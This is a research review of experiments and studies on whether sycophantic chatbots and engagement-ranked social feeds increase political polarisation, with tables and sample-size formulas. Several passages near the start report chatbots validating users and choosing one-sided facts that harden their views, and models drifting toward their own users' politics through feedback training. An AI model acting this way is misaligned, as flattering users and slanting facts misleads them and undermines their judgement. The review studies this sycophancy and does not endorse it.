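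Across the experiments, which also covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effects. People preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased. This would make sycophancy hard for users to correct, since they would be least suspicious of the chatbots that agreed with them.

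The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot with a neutral tone could therefore still harden someone's views by choosing facts that support them. This selection of facts resembles the difference in emphasis that the Princeton group found.

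However, the researchers had instructed these chatbots to be sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the ordinary versions in the same research had no effect on political attitudes.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot reduced differences between people who leaned in opposite directions. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as choosing investments, dividing money or judging a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who used the chatbot than among those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict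 the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

The gap probably narrowed because a slanted answer can still contain useful information. It narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. People may also discount flattery they have learned to expect. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less, but it did not become significantly wider than it was without a chatbot.

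Participants also found this more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. People may like a chatbot to be on their side but dislike obvious flattery, which would reconcile this result with the preference for agreement that Rathje and colleagues found. The result also means that developers who follow user ratings won't necessarily make their chatbots ever more sycophantic.

Most of the 30 tasks had little to do with party politics, where people may be less willing to consider opposing arguments. Still, the two studies together are evidence against the claim that today's ordinary chatbots make their users more extreme. They support a narrower concern about chatbots much more agreeable than the ones people are used to.

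Neither result is about hostility. The closest evidence is about personal quarrels. Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to accept responsibility and make up. Something similar could happen with political opponents, but a quarrel with a friend is different from dislike of a party's supporters.

### When users sort themselves between chatbots

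People can also choose a chatbot that suits their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that, given a choice between left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots for checking facts, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If each company then trains its chatbot on its own users' ratings, the chatbots could diverge politically and each attract an even more one-sided group of users.

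Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, combining an earlier experiment on people, new training experiments on language models, and a simulation.

| Step in the loop | What the researchers had evidence for | What the simulation assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose by politics | Among 1,884 Americans, Republicans were likelier to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, even when paid for accuracy | In its main version, users choose only by political fit |
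| Feedback changes the models | Models trained on opposite parties' simulated feedback gave different answers | Each model moves towards the average opinion of its own users |
| Changed models attract different users | No direct test | Users notice the new differences and respond to them |

In the second step, the researchers made two copies of the same model. They trained one on simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on the reverse. They based this feedback on the parties' answers to real opinion surveys. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ a lot. The copies chose different answers to 12%, 21% or 41% of the questions, depending on which of three models the researchers started with. In every run, the differences were on average in the expected political direction.

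The experiment shows that partisan feedback can have effects beyond the questions it covers. It doesn't reliably show how large those effects would be in real products, because the researchers deliberately used very lopsided audiences and strong training. With weaker training, the copies of two of the models differed on only 3% to 4% of questions.

The simulation then combined all the steps, using 5,000 users and four models that began with slightly different politics. In each round, users chose a model and the model moved towards its users' average opinion, while another force pulled all four models back towards a shared starting point. When users cared enough about politics and the models learned quickly enough, the small initial differences grew. Models that began to the left of the others generally stayed there. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, so that none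 learned mainly from its own users, most of the divergence disappeared.

The results depend on how strongly users respond to a model's politics. With two models to choose from, the chance of choosing the closer one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−2αd)

Here, 2d is how much closer one model is to the user than the other, and α is how strongly users respond to that difference. In the human experiment, Democrats' and Republicans' choices initially differed by 10.3 percentage points. That fits α = 1.03 if d is 0.10 and α = 2.07 if d is 0.05, but nobody knows how different the systems seemed to participants. Across the plausible range, the models drifted apart in some simulations and not in others.

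The current market also limits the loop. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT. About nine in ten chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT, though some use others too, so its audience can't be nearly as one-sided as those in the training experiment. Companies could also balance the feedback. In a small test, replacing each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole population reduced the share of differing answers from 32% to 4%.

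A single popular chatbot could divide its users by adapting to each of them. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that identified each user's party. One model then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while another did so for only 3% to 4%. They ran this test once per model, so it shows that such adaptation is possible but little more.

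### Chatbots that reduce hostility

An agreeable chatbot usually shows no party affiliation. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of agreement depends on the chatbot's apparent party. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

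The table compares each kind of chatbot with one that spoke for the participant's own party and agreed.

| Chatbot | Thermometer gap (points) | Satisfaction (1–5 scale) | Willingness to have such discussions again (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The largest difference came from a chatbot that supported the other party but agreed with the participant, mainly because people felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, the gap between their warmth towards the two parties was smaller mainly because they felt cooler towards their own. The result for chatbots that supported the other party and disagreed is less reliable, since it disappeared among participants who correctly recognised the chatbot's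 position.

People's own positions on the issue did not measurably change, but after a supporter of the other party agreed with them, they saw that party as closer to them on the issue. This shows that hostility can change without persuasion, and that agreement does not have to increase it.

All these effects are relative to a conversation with a supporter of the participant's own party who agreed with them, so they could reflect reduced hostility after the other conversations, increased hostility after that one, or both. When 1,627 participants answered another survey at least four weeks later, the groups no longer differed in affective polarisation. Participants liked the agreeing supporter of their own party best, so a company that followed its users' ratings would have little reason to offer the alternatives.

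The form of the conversation matters too. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view on an issue. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and 58 wrote an essay. The researchers measured how differently participants regarded people on the two sides.

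That difference shrank more when people defended their own view against the chatbot than when they argued against their own view (0.21 SD). The researchers had expected the reverse, because classroom studies suggest that playing devil's advocate makes people more open-minded. But people defending their own view hear the other side's case from the chatbot, while those playing devil's advocate hear the chatbot defend what they already believe. A cooperative discussion worked better than a debate for people arguing against their own view, but the format made no significant difference for those defending it.

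Overall, talking to a chatbot was no better than writing an essay, although the essay group was too small for a precise comparison. Defending one's own view against a chatbot also lowered support for democratic norms compared with writing an essay. So a conversation can make people like their opponents more without improving their other political attitudes.

### More partisan but more polite

In these experiments people talk only to the chatbot, but many people also use chatbots to write to one another. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They scored each comment's politics by comparing its words and phrases with those that members of Congress use.

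After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their side. But comments became less toxic and less hostile.

Wang and colleagues attribute the growth in partisanship to sycophancy. Comments that seemed to be written with a chatbot's help were more likely to echo the post they answered. This softened exchanges between opponents, but its stronger effect was to reinforce agreement between allies. Partisanship grew mostly among less active users, whose comments showed the most signs of AI help. Hostility fell even in comments that people seemed to have written themselves, perhaps because people are calmer when others on the forum are calm.

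The researchers could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Their tests make the 2022 midterms an unlikely explanation, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other change on the forum. Formal wording could also distort the measure of politics. Chatbots tend to write more formally than Reddit users, and if formal comments contain more of the phrases that politicians use, some people could score as more partisan without having changed their views.

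Wang and colleagues call the fall in hostile language a decline in affective polarisation, but they measured how people wrote, not how they felt. Someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an angry reply may be just as angry after posting it.

### Whether a few chatbots pull opinion together

Some writers expect chatbots to reverse the fragmentation they blame on cable television and social media. *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (Mihm, 2026) compares chatbots to the few American broadcast networks of the 1950s and 1960s, which gave most viewers much the same news. If millions of people get answers from a few models trained on similar text, those answers may be similar, and usually close to conventional opinion.

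The journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested part of this argument in a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, he had chatbots discuss 61 topics with simulated users, half of whom had political views based on those of real Americans. He found that all the major chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions. On average, they did so even when they had information about the user's politics.

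A chatbot can adapt to its users and still be more moderate than they are, so this need not contradict the audits. In Timoneda's experiment, two judges scored replies about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). After users had finished explaining their views, replies from the Chinese model DeepSeek averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. The users' politics made a 4-point difference to the replies, but both averages were probably less extreme than what the users had said. If people moved towards such replies, strong partisans would end up closer together, but a moderate who leaned slightly one way might not move towards the centre at all.

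The *Financial Times* analysis used simulated users, who have no opinions to change, so it can show only which way chatbots push. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable at best. Brady and Finkel reject its optimism in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, drawing on their years of research into what divides Americans. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is better evidence for the convergence argument because it measured real people's decisions, though few of those decisions were about politics.

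Convergence would also have drawbacks. Mihm warns of groupthink, since models give more weight to conventional wisdom than to minority views, which are sometimes right. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) uses the term "manufactured consensus" for the risk that a few chatbots shape many people's opinions without their noticing. It notes that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, so opinion might not converge halfway between the parties.

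How a chatbot accommodates its users can also change when a company updates the model. Timoneda compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Its average position had hardly changed, so an audit of the average alone would have missed the difference.

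## Why effects over years are hard to measure

The experiments described so far lasted from a few minutes to about six months, but hostility between American partisans has been growing for more than four decades. To study longer periods, researchers have compared countries, age groups, and places that got fast internet at different times. These comparisons can't separate the effects of ranking algorithms from the effects of everything else that arrived with the internet. Longer experiments could, but they face practical problems that a bigger sample doesn't always solve.

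### Twelve countries

If social media were the main cause of partisan hostility, hostility should have grown in most countries where people adopted social media. Boxell and colleagues combined 149 surveys from 12 wealthy democracies and converted the answers to a common 0 to 100 scale. The table gives the average yearly change in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of other parties.

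| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.56 | +0.28 | +0.93 |
| Switzerland | +0.51 | +0.68 | +0.04 |
| France | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.51 |
| Denmark | +0.21 | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| Canada | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| New Zealand | +0.14 | −0.27 | +0.34 |
| Japan | −0.03 | −0.23 | +0.66 |
| Australia | −0.05 | −0.47 | +0.05 |
| Britain | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
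| Norway | −0.15 | −0.30 | +0.04 |
| Sweden | −0.30 | −0.53 | +0.34 |
| Germany | −0.37 | −0.46 | −0.24 |

Over the whole period, the gap grew in six countries and shrank in six. People in Sweden and Germany also went online, yet the gap shrank there, so the internet alone can't be enough to cause a long-term rise. Hostility did not grow significantly faster in countries where the share of people getting news online grew faster. The clearest link was with polarisation among politicians.

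The whole-period figures include decades before social media existed, and the last two columns give more support to the theory that the internet contributes to partisan hostility. In every country except Switzerland, the trend in hostility was more upward after 2000 than before. A new influence common to all these countries could produce that pattern, and the internet is an obvious candidate. But the evidence is weak, because every country except Germany had only three to seven surveys after 2000, and the United States was the only one with a rise after 2000 that Boxell and colleagues could distinguish from zero.

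Even a firm link between internet use and partisan hostility would not show that algorithms were responsible. Their effects might also differ between countries, since a feed that favours attacks has more of them to show where politicians already attack each other. An average across 12 countries could hide such differences.

### Older Americans

The same three economists also compared groups within the United States. They found that polarisation grew more between 1996 and 2016 among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as older people, than among those most likely to use it (Brown University, 2017). The study measured political polarisation broadly, not only hostility.

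Suppose polarisation rose by 10 points among the old and 8 among the young. If other causes affected both groups equally, and the internet affected only its users, then the internet can't have added to the rise among the young.

Both of those assumptions could be wrong. Gentzkow, one of the three economists, points out that social media might drive polarisation among the young while something else drives it among the old. Social media might also affect older people who have never been online, either through their younger relatives or by changing what appears on television, as when a news programme takes its lead story from Twitter.

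These indirect effects would have to be large. If other causes added 3 points to both groups in the invented example, the internet would have added 7 points among old people who seldom use it and only 5 among the young. A Cato Institute research brief based on the study notes that such spillovers increase the internet's possible role, but concludes that they and the differences between groups would need to be quite large, relative to the direct effect, for the internet to be the main cause. The data also end before TikTok became popular in the United States.

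### Places that got fast internet first

People with broadband differ from people without it in age, income and education, so simply comparing their attitudes would be misleading. In *The Hostile Audience* (2017), Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar looked for something that affected access to broadband but had no other connection with partisan feeling, and chose state right-of-way laws. These laws limit how much towns can charge or obstruct companies that lay cable under public land. Where the limits were weaker, broadband was more expensive to build, so fewer companies offered it.

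Using large surveys from 2004 and 2008, the researchers estimated that partisan hostility would have been about 2 percentage points higher if every state had adopted the least restrictive laws on laying broadband cable. The laws were unrelated to a state's average income, or to partisan feeling in 2000, before most people had broadband. Replacing the laws with terrain, which also affects the cost of laying cable, gave very similar results. But the main analysis relies on differences between only 48 states, so it is less precise than the number of survey respondents suggests.

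Broadband probably had its effect through partisan news, which people with broadband consumed far more of than people with dial-up connections. This could matter even if the mix of news they read stayed the same. Someone who reads 20 articles a month that favour their party and 10 that favour the other has a surplus of 10. If broadband doubles their reading of both, the surplus becomes 20.

All of this happened before Facebook and Twitter started using engagement-maximising algorithms, which Farrell dates to around 2012. So the internet apparently increased hostility without them.

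Later studies cover the years when ranked feeds spread, but they mostly measure opinions and votes. Melnikov (2023) used survey answers from 1.77 million Americans between 2008 and 2017 in *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization*, and found that Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative after 3G mobile internet reached their area. Trussler (2020) found that the spread of broadband across congressional districts led fewer people to split their votes between parties. *Mobile Internet and the Rise of Communitarian Politics* followed 82,094 municipalities in 20 European countries and found that mobile internet increased support for nationalist parties.

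*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022) also concludes that internet and social media use have increased polarisation in established democracies. But someone whose town got 3G in 2010 gained news sites, online video, group chats and Facebook on their phone at the same time. A rollout study estimates the effect of all of these together, and ranking is only one part of that effect.

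### Effects that fade

Experiments can isolate the effect of ranking, but most are short, so researchers need to know how effects change over time. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) reviewed 77 treatments from 25 studies that tried to reduce partisan hostility, including correcting false beliefs about the other party and encouraging conversations with its supporters. On average, the treatments improved feelings toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Three-quarters of that improvement disappeared within a week and nearly all of it within two, according to *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (Rovine).

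The researchers also ran two experiments. One gave some of its 3,500 participants several treatments in one sitting, and the other, with more than 5,000, repeated a treatment over time. Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects.

How much a feed changes people over a year depends heavily on how fast its effects fade. If each week of exposure adds an effect b, and a share r of the existing effect survives to the next week, then

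total effect after n weeks = b × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If the effects do not fade, r is 1 and the total is b × n. The table uses b = 2.1 points, the change in warmth that Piccardi and colleagues found after a week with fewer hostile posts.

| Share surviving each week | After 1 week | After 10 weeks | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 13.7 | 20.9 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 21.0 | 109.2 |

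A one-week experiment can't distinguish between the three rows, even though the last is impossible on a 100-point scale. The first row uses the rate of fading that Rovine reports. At that rate, a feed's effect stops growing after about three weeks but lasts as long as the person keeps using the feed. So an effect that fades quickly can still matter, but it would not explain a decades-long rise unless the feeds themselves kept getting more hostile.

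The average effect of short treatments may not apply to feeds, which people use every day and which can also change the accounts they follow. The best evidence comes from longer experiments. Stray and colleagues suspect that the small effect they found was already close to its long-run level, because participants had used the altered feeds for months and people usually adjust to a platform change within about three months. This is plausible for direct reactions to posts but less convincing for slower changes, such as whom people follow.

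### Effects that persist because the system has learned

An effect can also outlast its cause because the recommender has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one case. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users ran a week-long campaign to discourage late-night use. It asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the app raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed.

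The campaign had the opposite effect. In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use was 14.75% higher that week in the treatment group than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the videos gave the recommender information it lacked. If an app rarely shows someone celebrity videos, it gets little data on whether they like them. When people responded to the celebrities, the app started recommending more games, anime and sports, which often appear in the feeds of people who like celebrity content. The share of civic news fell by about 1%, from 4.85% of recommendations. The number of civic news videos recommended still rose slightly, because people spent more time on the app.

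Viewing of live streams, which this recommender does not control, did not change. This suggests that the campaign did not simply make users fonder of celebrities or of the app in general. Recommendations increased most for the types of video most closely related to celebrity content, while users became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every type. Luo and colleagues take these results as evidence that the recommender had learned, but they inferred this from people's feeds and could not entirely rule out a change in the users. The effects are surprisingly large, given that the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the app shows a typical user each day.

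Something similar could happen after an election, although the experiment was not about politics. If a campaign leads someone to click on political posts for a month, the feed may keep showing them such posts after they would otherwise have lost interest. This feedback also complicates experiments that reorder posts with a browser extension. The platform still records what participants click on in the reordered feed, so its recommender may change which posts it sends.

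### Friends, politicians and creators

In the sleep campaign, what the app learned from treated users could also have changed its recommendations to the comparison group. Luo and colleagues say this would make the estimated effect too small. This problem is called interference, and it occurs when one participant's treatment affects other people.

Interference matters even more when researchers want to predict what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Suppose a calmer feed makes each user 1 point warmer towards the other party, and another point warmer if all their friends also get calmer feeds and stop sharing insults. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across the country will find an effect of about 1 point, because hardly any of their friends are in the treatment group, but changing everyone's feed would have an effect of 2 points. A larger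 sample of scattered users would make the 1-point estimate more precise but would still miss the effect of friends' feeds.

Experiments on small samples also can't measure how politicians and creators would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. A senator whose attacks on the other party reach a million people won't notice if a few thousand of them see fewer of those attacks during an experiment.

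### Established users and blunt measures

Most experiments recruit people who already use the platform. As Gauthier and colleagues argue about X, taking an algorithm away for seven weeks may not undo the effects of years of using it.

Feelings about parties are also hard to shift. Many people have identified with a party since they were young, and seven weeks of slightly different posts add little to what they know about it. Survey answers can also hide changes. Someone who gives the other party a 0 may be showing support for their own side more than reporting a feeling, and that answer won't change much when their feed does. A person who has already answered 0 also can't give a lower rating later. Because the average rating of the other party is about 20, this may hide some increases in hostility.

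People also drop out of long studies. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. Random dropout only makes the results less precise, but if different kinds of people leave each group, the study can show a false effect. In the X experiment, 22.7% of the people assigned to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. The difference could be chance, and Gauthier and colleagues found that dropout did not explain their results. But if the extra people who left had been one standard deviation more hostile than those who stayed, their departure alone would have made the group look 0.023 SD less hostile, which is nearly as large as the effect Stray and colleagues found. Adjusting for each person's answers before the experiment removes much of this bias, but not the part that comes from changes during the experiment.

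The platform may also change during the study, as Facebook did with its emergency measures in 2020. Over a five-year experiment, "the algorithm" might be several quite different systems, and the result would be an average of their effects.

### How many people an experiment needs

The effects in the large feed experiments were around 0.03 SD or smaller. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

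n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real). For an effect of 0.03 SD, n is 15.68 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group.

Surveying participants before the experiment reduces the number needed, because researchers can then account for most of the existing differences between people. If ratings before and after the experiment have a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.8 gives a multiplier of 0.36, so the experiment needs about 6,300 people per group.

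| Situation | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.03 SD, no survey beforehand | 17,400 |
| Effect of 0.03 SD, correlation of 0.8 | 6,300 |
| Effect of 0.03 SD, correlation of 0.6 | 11,200 |
| Only half the treatment group uses the new feed, correlation of 0.8 | 25,100 |

The third row matters for long studies because the correlation between two surveys tends to fall as the time between them grows. In the last row, the average effect on the group is halved, so the required sample size quadruples.

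These numbers include only people who answer the final survey. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, only 22% of those who answered the first survey also answered the final one. At that rate, a study would need more than 56,000 people at the start to end with two groups of 6,300.

The 2020 Facebook experiments had margins of error of about ±0.03 SD, so they would have detected a true effect of 0.03 SD only about half the time.

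An effect could be important for the country and still be far too small to detect in a year. Suppose feeds cause a quarter of the national rise in the thermometer gap, or 0.15 points a year. That is 0.0056 standard deviations, based on the spread of answers in 1978. Detecting it after one year would take about 180,000 people per group, even if people's answers at the start and end of the study had a correlation of 0.8. If the effect added up for five years, about 7,200 per group would be enough, as long as the correlation held and those people were still answering surveys.

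### What "three years of polarisation" means

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues describe their 2.1-point warming as equivalent to three years of the national trend. This roughly matches Boxell and colleagues' estimate that Americans' ratings of other parties fell by an average of 0.62 points a year, a rate at which a 2.1-point change would take 3.4 years.

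How many years of rising hostility an effect equals depends on the period used for the comparison. Stray and colleagues found a 1.5-point reduction in the thermometer gap, which equals 5.4 years of increase at the rate before 2000 but only 1.6 years at the rate since then. The average effect in the review by Holliday and colleagues, 5.4 points, equals nine years of increase at 0.6 points a year. But Rovine reports that hostility rose by about 7% between the 2016 and 2020 elections alone, and at that rate the same effect equals about three years.

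Comparing an experiment's effect with the long-term rise in partisan hostility can also make a temporary change seem lasting. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* reports an experiment in which supporters of opposing parties talked about their idea of a perfect day. One conversation reduced hostility by as much as it had risen in about two decades, but the effect was gone within three months. The size of the initial effect is not evidence that repeated conversations would undo decades of rising hostility.

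The experiment on X shows that hostile posts can affect people's feelings, which is necessary for feeds to have contributed to the rise. But an effect of this size does not show that feeds caused the rise. Opening a window may cool a room by as much as it warmed during the afternoon, even if the sun did all the warming. To estimate how much feeds contributed, researchers would also need to know how many more hostile posts people have seen because of ranking, and how much of the effect lasts.

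An experiment measures changes in the same people over days or months. The national average for partisan hostility can rise even if no one's feelings change, because younger voters replace older ones who die, or because people with mild feelings stop identifying with a party and are no longer counted.

### Designs that would do better

Randomising whole communities would remove some of the interference. A platform could change the feed for everyone in some towns and leave it alone in others, so that most of a person's local friends had the same feed. It could also introduce a new ranking to towns in random order, with some getting it a year or two before others. This staggered introduction would resemble the broadband studies, except that only the ranking would change.

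The disadvantage is that people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each additional person provides less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × c

where m is the number of people surveyed in each town and c measures how alike they are. If c is 0.01 and researchers survey 100 people per town, the 6,300 people per group become about 12,500, in 125 towns. With 1,000 people per town, they become about 69,000, in 69 towns. It is therefore better to survey a few people in many towns. But senators and popular creators have audiences in all of them, so this design would still miss much of how they respond.

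Following new users would deal with the problem of earlier exposure. Researchers could randomly assign people to a ranked or chronological feed when they join a platform, then survey them every year, including those who leave. They would need to pay participants enough to keep them answering and track their use of other platforms, because someone with a chronological feed on one app may still see a ranked feed on TikTok. People who join an established platform late may be unusual, so a new platform would be a better place to start.

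When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of users on the chronological feed, and it later used that group in its research on political amplification. Surveying those users and a group with the ranked feed about the political parties would have provided a randomised comparison over several years.

Outside researchers can't create such a group by themselves, but the European Union's Digital Services Act gives them a right to request some of the data. The law covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules on access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which for many large platforms is Ireland's, and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. Their project must help explain serious risks in the EU, which include harm to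 public debate and elections. They can ask for records of what individual users saw and the results of a platform's own tests.

Regulators and platforms have also been in conflict over researchers' access to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this data too difficult for researchers to obtain. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

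Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request for non-public data if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The law doesn't require platforms to run new experiments, so researchers can study a long-term comparison group only if a company has chosen to keep one. Because projects must concern risks in the EU, the data are more likely to help explain hostility between parties in Germany or France than in the United States, where it has grown the most.
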